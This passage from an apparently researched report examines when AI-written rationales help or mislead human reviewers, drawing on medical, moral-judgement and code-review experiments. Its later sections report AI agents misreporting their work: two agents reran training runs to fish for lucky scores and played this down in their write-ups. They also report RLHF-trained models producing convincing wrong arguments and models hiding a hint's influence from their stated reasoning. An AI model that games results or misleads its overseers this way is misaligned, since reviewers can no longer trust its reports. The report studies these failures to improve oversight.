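| Less accurate, less sure | +4.8 | −3.0 | 38% | 86% |

With an AI that is right 73% of the time and k = 1, only the more accurate but less confident students would have done better without explanations. These students knew enough to resist some wrong advice but seem to have doubted themselves when they read an argument for that advice. With k = 10, the explanations would have been worth showing only to the less accurate and more confident students.

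This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis. Among the less sure students, wrong explanations lowered scores by 9.4 points more in the more accurate half than in the less accurate half, but the standard error of that difference is about 6 points. It would be premature to use this result to decide who sees a rationale.

Khanna and colleagues estimate that explaining advice only to the less accurate half of students would raise the net benefit from 3.3 points to 4.7. But 4.7 is the benefit for that half alone. The other half would gain nothing, so the average across all students would be about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 from explaining the advice to everyone. Their proposal to show explanations only when the AI is confident seems to have the same flaw, because the rule would apply to just 52% of cases. It would also do little to filter out errors, since the AI was right in 74.4% of the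 cases where it was confident, compared with 73.4% overall.

The idea behind that second proposal is still sound when confidence tracks accuracy. Suppose an agent's changes to documentation are correct 98% of the time and its changes to database code 75% of the time. With the gain and loss from the medical experiment and k = 10, a team should show rationales for the documentation changes and withhold them for the database changes. Averaging accuracy across all the agent's changes would hide this difference.

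### Lay people and doctors judging skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025 preprint; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared several kinds of explanation in experiments with lay people and doctors. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten photographs and wrong on two. In a harder experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed in their own diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time.

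Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some people also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, some similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and some a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how many points people's accuracy changed between their unaided and aided judgements.

| Shown with the prediction | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, all cases |
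|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

Even when the AI gave no explanation, its wrong predictions hurt lay people's performance more than its right ones helped. People still did better overall with the AI because it was right five times as often as it was wrong.

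Compared with showing the prediction and confidence alone, adding the written explanation gained 4.8 points when the AI was right and lost a further 6.5 when it was wrong. For k = 1, showing the explanation therefore breaks even when the AI is right about 58% of the time. The AI was right on 83% of the photographs, so the explanation was worth showing if k was below about 3.7. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself (p = .18 and p = .11), but written explanations did significantly widen the gap between right and wrong cases (p = .035).

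A separate system made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave the language model the result and asked it for reasons, listing only criteria it was certain of. Xu and colleagues note that these instructions may have made it sound more confident. The explanations rarely described features that weren't there. For example, when the diagnostic system mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation correctly described the mole as asymmetrical. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too.

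A rationale can mislead people without containing a false statement. In an experiment described in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays. Correct explanations helped when the AI's advice was right, but led people to agree with the AI when it was wrong. Incorrect explanations hurt people's performance when the AI was right. A team that checks only whether the statements in a rationale are true could end up showing reviewers the most effective arguments for wrong outputs.

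### Whether expertise protects reviewers

The physicians seemed to respond very differently from the lay people. They gained the most from the prediction and confidence alone and the least from written explanations, and their accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's article for MIT, reports that clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance". Xu, the lead author, told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas lay people may use the explanation to form their opinion.

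That account is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Each physician saw about two or three wrong predictions, and so had on average roughly 0.3 correct answers that a wrong prediction could overturn. Their accuracy could hardly have fallen, however much they deferred to the AI. Physicians also did worse with written explanations than with the bare prediction, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .21).

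Xu and colleagues tried to get around differences in difficulty by giving medical students the same task. They counted people as deferential if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong, and found more such people among the students than among the physicians. But this measure also counts people who simply lacked the skill to get those cases right. If physicians had an 11.5% chance of getting each of those cases right by themselves, about three quarters of them would have counted as deferential without seeing the AI's answers.

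The finding that people defer more when they see the AI's answer first is based on the same measure. Some participants judged each photograph before seeing any AI output, and others saw the output first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the university department where Xu works, says that physicians who saw the AI first became "noticeably more likely to defer to it". In the preprint, the share of deferential physicians rose by 19 points among those who saw written explanations first, and the share of deferential lay people rose by an average of 8 points across all kinds of explanation. None of these increases was statistically significant, and the order made no clear difference to final accuracy in either group, so the case for commit-first review has to rest on other studies.

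Explanations helped specialists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations (p = .013), on a score that gave equal weight to melanomas and harmless cases. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average doesn't show whether the explanations also made wrong predictions more convincing, but it is evidence against a general rule that experts are better off without explanations.

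These results suggest that job titles are a poor guide to who should see a rationale. Whether reviewers can check the particular claim probably matters more. A reviewer who knows that `entries[-0:]` returns the whole list can use the sentence on n = 0 to find the bug. An equally senior programmer who works mainly in another language may read the same sentence much as a lay person reads an explanation of a mole, without being able to check it.

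### Whether people are more careful when something is at stake

Many of the experiments on rationales used online workers with little to lose, and professionals might read more carefully. But the medical students had a reason to be careful, because part of their pay depended on their accuracy, and accurate answers also increased a donation to patients with a serious disease. They earned about 108 yuan ($15) on average for a one-hour session, around five times the local hourly minimum wage.

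The payment rule penalized misplaced certainty. Each time students divided 100 points among five drugs, they earned 2 yuan for putting all the points on the right drug, 1.2 yuan for spreading them evenly, and nothing for putting them all on one wrong drug. When the advice was wrong, and certainty was most likely to cost them money, students who saw an explanation concentrated their points more than students who saw the same advice unexplained. On a scale from 0.2 for an even spread to 1 for complete certainty, students averaged 0.89 with explanations and 0.84 without.

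Fifteen dollars is still far less than what is at stake when a doctor treats a patient or an engineer releases software to millions of people. Small penalties for wrong answers helped only slightly in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, but larger or more personal consequences could have a stronger effect. Even the general practitioners in Goddard's experiment and the pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study sometimes abandoned correct judgements after wrong advice, although neither study tested whether a rationale made this more likely.

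Real work also has pressures that these experiments lacked. The medical students had only 15 cases and no colleagues waiting for them. Programmers who are responsible for what they merge have more reason to check a rationale, but they may have less time to do it. The experiments with online workers and medical students can't show whether the added responsibility or the lack of time matters more.

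### Estimating the gain and the loss for a team

A team can estimate its gain and loss by showing the rationale to a random half of its reviewers and comparing acceptance rates between the two halves. The loss is harder to estimate because incorrect changes are less common. If reviewers accept about half of the incorrect changes, the team needs roughly 200 judgements of them with the rationale and 200 without it to estimate the loss to within 10 points. Even with 1,028 judgements of wrong advice, the medical experiment measured the loss only to within about 3 points.

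Until a team has such data, it can consider how the decision would change as the AI improves. If the gain and loss stayed as they were in the medical experiment, showing explanations would be justified for any k below about 12 if the AI were right 90% of the time, and for any k below about 24 if it were right 95% of the time. Models newer than GPT-4o are right more often on many tasks, which favours showing rationales. But Khanna and colleagues expect better models to write more persuasive explanations for their wrong answers too, which would increase the loss. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot.

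### Keeping rationales that reviewers don't see first

A rationale withheld during review can still be kept, because it can be useful later for auditing, learning and contesting decisions. The break-even calculation leaves out these uses, since it covers only the reviewer's immediate decision.

If a user complains that the activity log shows entries they had chosen to hide, the sentence on n = 0 is a useful lead for the investigator. It suggests that the agent misunderstood how Python slices lists and may have made the same mistake in other code. The investigator would have to search the code to confirm this, because the sentence may not be faithful. Without the sentence, however, they might fix one function and not think to look for others.

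Reviewers can also learn from rationales they read after deciding. Someone who approved a correct change without understanding it can find out why it works, and someone who rejected it can see what they missed. But they can also learn something false. A newcomer to Python who read the sentence on n = 0 might conclude that `entries[-0:]` is empty. A rationale used for teaching therefore needs more checking than one only kept on file.

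People also need reasons to contest a decision. A patient who doubts a diagnosis, or a programmer whose change an AI reviewer has rejected, needs to know the grounds for the decision to answer them. Even a bad rationale is valuable to them, because it gives them something specific to refute.

Legal duties may also limit what an organisation can withhold. Khanna and colleagues describe the European Union's AI Act as requiring explanations for high-risk systems. The provision they cite, Article 13, requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. That wording doesn't obviously require every output to come with a written rationale before anyone has judged it, and a rationale that leads people to follow wrong outputs would hardly help them use the system appropriately. An organisation could keep the rationale on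 record, give reviewers the AI's error rate for that kind of case, and let them open the rationale after they make a first judgement.

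## Which flaws in a rationale readers catch and which they miss

Once reviewers open a rationale, its value depends partly on whether they notice its flaws. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 online workers by planting flaws in rationales. Each worker saw a photograph with a short description of a social situation, one step-by-step rationale from an AI model, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system, both out of seven.

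The researchers started from rationales that two annotators had found free of errors. They left some of these clean and planted one flaw in each of the others:

- an omission, which removes a premise or step that the conclusion needs
- a contradiction, which makes one step conflict with another
- a hallucination, which adds a detail found in neither the photograph nor the description

They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged rationales and "definitely" or "it is evident that" in confident ones. Half of the verdicts were wrong according to the benchmark that supplied the scenarios.

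### Why omissions are hard to see

The table shows how often readers said that a rationale contained an error.

| Planted flaw | All verdicts | Points above clean | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 15.5% | – | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 23.9 | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 53.5 | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 50.8 | 51% | 78% |

Since 15.5% of readers flagged a clean rationale, some of those who flagged an omission would probably have flagged the rationale anyway. Subtracting them leaves about 24 readers in 100 who responded to the omission itself, or 28% of those who would not have flagged a clean rationale. Both estimates may be too high, because readers only answered yes or no, and some may have had a different "error" in mind.

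Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but to notice an omission they have to work out what should have been there. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may also assume a missing step was too obvious to mention. This is often reasonable, since any readable rationale leaves some steps out.

The sentence on n = 0 has this kind of flaw because it relies on the false premise that the slice is empty without stating it. A reader who supplies that premise without thinking repeats the agent's mistake.

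Omissions also seem to be the most common flaw in untampered rationales. Park and colleagues used a language model to find flaws in rationales from six AI models, and report omissions in roughly 56–68% of them. But they also report an overall error rate of 23% under the same prompt, so 56–68% is probably the share of flawed rationales that contain omissions.

Length may make missing premises even harder to spot. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find the errors in an example trace. Several complained that it was too long, and four said they couldn't trace premises to conclusions.

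### Agreeing with the verdict

Readers who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to flag an error (a correlation of −.29), and so were those who trusted the system more (−.45). These correlations don't establish that people stop checking once they like the answer. Readers answered the question about errors first, so those who had just found one had a reason to lower their other ratings. Park and colleagues say that their findings don't show that agreement reduces attention.

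The comparison between right and wrong verdicts is more informative, because the researchers decided which verdict each reader saw. Wrong verdicts raised the share of readers who flagged an error by 17 to 27 percentage points for flawed rationales, but also by 23 points for clean ones, so they did not make readers better at telling the two apart. Some readers may have counted the wrong verdict itself as the error, which would be a reasonable answer to the question.

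When the verdict was right, readers flagged 4% of clean rationales and 31% of those with an omission. A reviewer who has already decided that a function works probably reads its rationale much as these readers did, even if the function has a bug.

Park and colleagues also report that 27.5% of readers shown an omission both missed it and gave a high rating for agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations. Because half of the verdicts were correct, these percentages don't measure how often readers wrongly accepted a verdict.

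### Confident wording

Readers flagged 50.4% of hedged rationales, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Agreement and trust barely changed, so a survey of reviewers' trust would miss the difference in flagging. The stable agreement and trust fit an earlier finding by Marusich and colleagues that extremely persuasive language made people no more likely to follow an AI than neutral language did.

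The percentages for tone seem to include the clean rationales, since readers flagged about 58% of the flawed ones on average. Confident wording may therefore have made readers less willing to report any error, rather than worse at recognising real ones, though they would catch fewer flaws in either case. The effect was strongest for omissions, where readers have the least evidence of a flaw. But the gap between confident and neutral wording is only about one and a half standard errors in the raw figures, so its size is uncertain.

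### From moral judgements to technical review

People can often judge a moral verdict without help from a rationale. When the reasoning was clean, readers rated their agreement with right verdicts at an average of 5.86 out of seven and with wrong ones at 2.54. When the reasoning omitted something, agreement with wrong verdicts still averaged 2.81. Readers often missed the flaws in the reasoning, but it led few of them to a wrong conclusion. A programmer reviewing unfamiliar code may have no independent opinion of it, so a missed flaw could do more damage.

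Invented details may also be harder to catch in technical work. The readers could compare each rationale with a photograph on the same screen, whereas a reviewer who reads that "the settings page rejects zero" has to open another file to check. The readers were also asked directly whether the description contained an error, which may have prompted them to look for one, and reviewers usually aren't asked this. On the other hand, a programmer can run the code, and an expert may know which premise an argument needs.

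The detection rates therefore shouldn't be used as estimates for code review. The difficulty of catching omissions seems more likely to carry over, because readers have to notice that something is missing, whatever the subject.

### Training for approval

A wrong rationale can be as fluent as a right one, partly because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model to get high predicted ratings. If raters approve of a convincing wrong answer, the training rewards it as it would a right one.

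Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affected human judgement. They wanted to know whether it could produce models that mislead people without anyone intending it, unlike models that researchers have built to mislead on purpose. In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after seeing a model's answer and its argument. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run tests.

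| Task and what training rewarded | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong-acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. In one of the reading experiments, evaluators did worse than chance. Before training, models sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other, which made their errors easy to spot. After training, their arguments were more consistent and used invented or selectively chosen quotations that evaluators found more convincing.

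Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) reports a partial rerun of the study and describes two serious problems with the original. The training code cut the stories so short that an estimated 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The model that scored the arguments never saw the story, so it could reward them only for sounding right. In a rerun with the full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

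They reran only the reading experiment based on chatbot users' preferences and did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming training. Wen's team told them that the limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators often can't check a long text either. The human results still show that people found wrong arguments more convincing after training in which the arguments couldn't be checked against the story, but not how often training with better information produces such arguments.

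The programming result should be read differently because those evaluators saw only code, with no argument for it. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, and some of the wrong programs this produced passed every one of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Problems with cut-off inputs also affected roughly a third of the programming tasks, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

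*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related trade-off. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, well above the share before training. On a test set about marketplace products, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Paltering resembles omission because the true statements usually mislead by leaving something out.

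### Reasons that never reach the page

A rationale can also omit the real reason for an output. Researchers usually test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers can check whether its stated reasoning describes that influence. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that such cues could change answers without appearing in the stated reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported in 2025 that the reasoning described the hint's influence in 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

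Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reviews both studies and extends the test to 12 open-weight models. The models acknowledged a hint's influence at rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%, so no single figure describes AI rationales in general. They did so only 35.5% of the time when the hint was about their own earlier answer, compared with 53.9% when it was a person's opinion.

Those rates come from judging the reasoning trace, which many reviewers never see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the trace with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a wrong hint. In 55.4% of them, the trace contained words related to the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither contained such words. Across 819 cases, one model's answers never mentioned the hint, although 93% of its traces did.

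Matching words is a crude measure because some words on the list, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", can easily appear by chance in a trace of several thousand words. A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it mattered, for example by writing that the professor prefers B, promising to check independently, and then finding reasons for B. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a related word appeared in the trace or the answer in 97.6% of cases, but a language model judging the reasoning found an acknowledgement in only 53.9%.

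Even reading a model's whole reasoning trace may reveal less than it seems to. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as a language model that read the full trace.

An unfaithful rationale can also keep a reviewer from finding related faults. Suppose the coding agent had copied its slice from an older function in the same project, then written the sentence about empty slices afterwards. The description wouldn't mention the older function, so even a careful reviewer would have no reason to look there and find the same bug.

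### Write-ups that overstate results without a false sentence

Reports on larger projects have the same weakness. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Adjusted for training speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's did not improve performance.

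The two agents' write-ups gave a better impression of their work than their records did. Both agents had rerun nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. The records show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail, although these contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

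Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". A reviewer who checked every sentence might have found nothing to correct, yet the number of runs alone can change what a result means. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above a typical one, even if the method does nothing. Without the number of runs, a reader can't tell such a score from a real improvement.

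EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports on a December 2026 study in which reviewers found integrity defects in 84% of 135 papers written by AI agents. The article also notes the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

### What to look for

These studies suggest reading a rationale for what it leaves out as well as what it gets wrong. Whenever a description contains "because", the reviewer can ask what else must be true for the reason to support the conclusion. For the activity log, that is the missing premise about the slice, which is easy to test once someone writes it down.

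Park and colleagues found some evidence that a specific question helps, though only for AI models acting as reviewers. When asked a general question about errors, the models caught 31% of omissions. When the prompt listed the possible kinds of flaw, they caught 79% and wrongly flagged 20% of clean rationales. When the prompt asked only about omissions, they caught 90% but also flagged half of the clean rationales. Human reviewers might likewise do better with a short list of possible flaws than with an instruction to look for gaps, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

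Reviewers should also look for cases missing from the tests described in the rationale. For the log function, the passing tests with n = 1 and n = 5 leave out n = 0, an empty log, and an n larger than the log's length. Such cases deserve attention first because a wrong program can pass several simple tests, as happened in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues. A report on an experiment may similarly omit the number of runs, any results the author discarded, and a comparison with the method's new part removed.

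An agent that makes a confident claim should state how it checked it. "The function handles n = 0" sounds certain but doesn't explain how the agent knows. If the agent instead writes "Calling the function with n = 0 on a log of three entries returned an empty list", a reviewer can repeat the test and discover that the claim is false. Asking agents to hedge more would help less, since readers flagged hedged rationales only slightly more often than neutral ones. If the description gives no check for a case that matters, the reviewer should treat that case as untested.

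## Reviewing generated code that comes with an explanation

Programmers reviewing code can compare an explanation with the code line by line. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers do this when the explanation omits something, adds something or gets something wrong. The 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, judged short checks that an AI model had written for Python functions.

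### An assertion that fails on duplicates

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. Programmers often use one to check a function's result. For the activity log, `assert len(result) <= n` checks that the function returns no more entries than the user asked for. It passes with n = 1 and n = 5 and fails with n = 0. Some researchers have proposed that developers review short assertions like this instead of all the code an AI has written. This works only if developers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

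Kaufman and colleagues used 26 functions from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises for testing AI models. Each function had one correct and one incorrect assertion. An assertion counted as correct if it never raised an error when the function behaved as documented, and as incorrect otherwise. Each participant judged ten assertions, assuming that the functions themselves worked, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

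One function takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. For [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it returns [2, 3]. This is the incorrect assertion, with the variables renamed for clarity:

```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in first if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The assertion keeps each value in the first list that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result, then sorts the kept values and checks that they match the result. The "exactly once" condition counts occurrences in the result, not in the first list, so it doesn't remove repeats, though it looks as if it does. If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, compares [1] with [1, 1], and raises an error.

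The function's documentation gives two examples, and the assertion passes both. One example contains a repeated element, but it is in the second list, where repeats don't make the assertion fail. A programmer who tried only these examples would see no failure, like the reviewer who sees the activity log pass with n = 1 and n = 5.

Of the participants who saw this assertion, 10% recognised it as incorrect and the other 90% accepted it. Of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function, 92% accepted it, which is almost the same rate. This function had the largest difference in accuracy between its two assertions, and only about 14 people judged a typical assertion, so the exact percentages mean little. The pattern was reversed for a function that deals with matching parentheses, where 82% recognised the incorrect assertion and only 18% accepted the correct one.

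Across all the functions, participants accurately judged 73.9% of correct assertions and 49.0% of incorrect ones. They therefore accepted 51.0% of the incorrect assertions, which made them about 1.4 times as likely to accept a correct assertion as an incorrect one. Their discrimination (d′) was about 0.62 and their readiness to accept (c) about 0.33. Someone with the same discrimination but no leaning towards acceptance would have been right about 62% of the time on both kinds of assertion. The difference between 74% and 49% therefore mainly reflects how readily participants accepted assertions, and the 62% reflects how hard they found the task.

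Leaning towards acceptance may have been reasonable for participants who expected most of the assertions to be correct, as they might at work. In the experiment, half were incorrect. If 80% had been correct and the acceptance rates had stayed the same, about 15% of the accepted assertions would have been incorrect, a small improvement on the 20% without review, given that participants spent about two minutes on each assertion.

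Confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether people were right or wrong, so a team couldn't use it to choose which judgements to recheck. Experience with programming, Python, writing assertions or using language models didn't predict accuracy either.

A correct assertion can also miss faults. The correct assertion for the shared elements requires that the result be sorted, have no repeats, and contain only elements found in both lists. An empty list always meets these requirements, so the assertion would pass a broken function that always returned an empty list. Participants rated how fully each assertion captured what the function should do, and for correct assertions these ratings correlated only weakly (.18) with a separate measure of how many bugs the assertion could catch.

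### What the comments changed

Most assertions came with a plain-English comment, also written by a language model. Kaufman and colleagues varied how well the comment matched the assertion. The examples below paraphrase comments on the correct assertion for the shared elements. The times are averages from a statistical model.

| Comment | Relation to the assertion | Example | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
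| Exact | States the same conditions | Every element is in both lists, and the result is sorted without repeats | 114.5 s |
| Under-specified | Leaves out a condition | Says nothing about repeats | 111.8 s |
| Over-specified | Adds a condition | Also requires each element to occur only once in each list | 109.6 s |
| Incorrect | Leaves out one condition and adds another | Requires every shared element, but no sorting | 105.3 s |
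| None | – | – | 94.3 s |

The comments described the assertions but gave no argument that they were correct. An accurate comment on an incorrect assertion could therefore help people understand the code without revealing the error.

Kaufman and colleagues found that comments, even exact ones, did not significantly improve accuracy, although they had predicted an improvement. The effect of having a comment also did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect assertions. If the comments had mainly made people more willing to accept assertions, accuracy would have risen on correct assertions and fallen on incorrect ones. So there was no sign that comments in general informed or persuaded people, although the experiment could have missed small effects of both kinds.

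Under-specified comments did affect accuracy. People who read one had 42% lower odds of judging an assertion correctly than people who read an exact comment (odds ratio 0.58, p = .037).

Under-specified comments also made people more confident, this time compared with people who saw no comment. Average confidence was 4.25 out of 5 with an under-specified comment and 3.99 with none (p = .005).

The study doesn't establish that a poor comment is worse than no comment, although the paper's abstract can give that impression by putting these two results in one sentence. Accuracy was lower with under-specified comments (54.3%) than with none (62.7%), but the difference is only about one and a half standard errors, and Kaufman and colleagues describe it as anecdotal. The abstract also refers to "low-quality explanations", although the lower accuracy was found for under-specified comments, not for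 comments that added a condition or were incorrect. That result was one of several possible comparisons between kinds of comment, so its p-value of .037 is only moderate evidence.

If the effect is real, it fits the finding that people looking for flaws in moral reasoning missed most of the omissions. An under-specified comment also leaves something out. Everything it does say agrees with the code, so a reader who checks each statement finds nothing wrong and may think they have understood the whole assertion. The higher confidence is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it.

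People also spent 11 to 20 seconds longer on an assertion with a comment than on one without, but were no more accurate.

### How programmers reached their judgements

To find out why people missed incorrect assertions, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while they judged assertions for five of the functions. All the assertions had exact comments. In 31 of the 50 responses, people first read the documentation or the comment and then looked at the code to confirm what they had understood. They used five strategies, often more than one at a time:

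- comparing each condition in the assertion with a condition in the documentation
- following the data through the assertion step by step
- trying an example that the assertion should pass
- trying an example that might make it fail
- relying on intuition

Comparing an assertion's conditions with the documentation works well when the assertion is missing a condition. One participant noticed straight away that an assertion didn't check whether the numbers were integers, which the documentation required. The comparison probably works badly for the incorrect assertion about shared elements, because everything in the documentation seems to have a counterpart in it. "Sorted" matches `sorted`, "common" matches `x in second`, and "unique" seems to match `result.count(x) == 1`. To find the fault, a reviewer has to work out what the conditions do together.

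An example with a repeated element would expose it, but people seldom looked for such examples unless they were already suspicious. They judged an assertion incorrect in 29 responses and used a failing example in 18 of these. In 14 of the 18, they used the example to confirm a suspicion they already had. A few tried to break an assertion that seemed right to them.

Intuition played a part in 12 responses, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. This doesn't prove that intuition caused the mistakes, since people may have relied on it when they found an assertion difficult.

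The response times in the main experiment suggest that people often accepted incorrect assertions too quickly. Those who recognised an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted it took 97. With correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time. But making reviewers slow down wouldn't necessarily help, because comments slowed them down without improving their accuracy. It probably matters more whether they use the time to try a case that could fail.

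The experiment used only assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. How well people judge a given assertion shouldn't depend on which model wrote it, but the mistakes newer models still make may be harder or easier to spot. The functions were also only a few lines long, and Kaufman and colleagues expect people to do worse with more complex code.

### What steers reviewers of larger changes

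Experiments with larger changes have mostly varied something other than the rationale. On GitHub, a reviewer can propose replacement code in a comment, and others can accept it with a single click. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh et al., 2026), 385 participants reviewed a change and decided whether to accept such a revision. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI.

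Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. There was no statistical support for an effect of the label, or for the label changing the effect of complexity. The experiment didn't vary the explanation, so it can't show whether people rely more on a rationale when code is harder to read, although this seems likely. The effect of complexity matters for teams whose changes are getting larger, as at Meta. A reviewer can easily test the faulty slice in the activity log when it is the whole change, but may be more inclined to accept the description of it when it is surrounded by several hundred new lines.

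Reviewers may also follow a text that criticises the code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 29 experienced developers wrote 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs into which the researchers had inserted faults. The developers wrote a third of the reviews without help and another third starting from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit, cut or extend. For the rest, they started from a review that covered every inserted fault. The researchers had written these starting reviews themselves but told participants that they were automated.

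Participants kept an average of 89% of the issues that GPT-4 had raised. Many of those issues were real, so this figure doesn't by itself suggest overreliance. The results for the inserted faults are a better sign of it. GPT-4's reviews already listed 42% of these faults on average, yet participants who started from the reviews ended up with a median of 50%, the same as unaided participants. If they had kept all of GPT-4's finds and then spotted half of the remaining faults, they would have reached about 71%.

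That estimate is rough. GPT-4 may have found the easier faults, leaving harder ones for the participants. The study was also small. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a fault is almost exactly zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double.

The comments on individual lines suggest why the two kinds of help could cancel out. Unaided participants commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's reviews. Both groups commented on about the same number of lines per review, so the unaided participants looked in more varied places. Participants with an AI review tended to stay near the lines it mentioned. Two colleagues who start from the same AI review of a change may therefore be less likely to notice different problems.

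When participants started from GPT-4's comments, they also added issues of their own, which made up about 4.7 of the 11.8 issues in an average review. Two outside developers rated the additional issues from GPT-4 as less serious than the inserted faults, with an average severity of 1.6 compared with 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 3. In one program, GPT-4 missed a line that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

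Neither kind of automated review saved time or significantly changed participants' confidence. Unaided reviews averaged 42 minutes and assisted ones 56 or 57, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who received the complete review usually kept its reports of all the inserted faults in their final review. An AI reviewer more capable than GPT-4 could therefore help a great deal with the faults it finds, but human reviewers might still pay less attention to the code it doesn't mention. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the person has inspected the code.

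These results don't carry over directly to change descriptions, because an AI review gives reasons to doubt code, whereas a change description usually gives reasons to accept it. But both direct a reviewer's attention, so a description that covers three files and omits a fourth may have much the same effect as GPT-4's comments. File order can also affect attention. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first.

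An earlier experiment on human comments had a more favourable result. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 developers to each review one of two Java changes. Each change had three bugs, two of the same type and one of another. Half of the developers saw a comment, apparently from a previous reviewer, that correctly pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers tested whether this helped people find the other bug of that type and whether it distracted them from the third.

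| Type of bug in the comment | Found the similar bug: comment / no comment | Found the other type: comment / no comment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value passed to a function | 13 of 21 / 2 of 17 | 14 of 21 / 14 of 17 |
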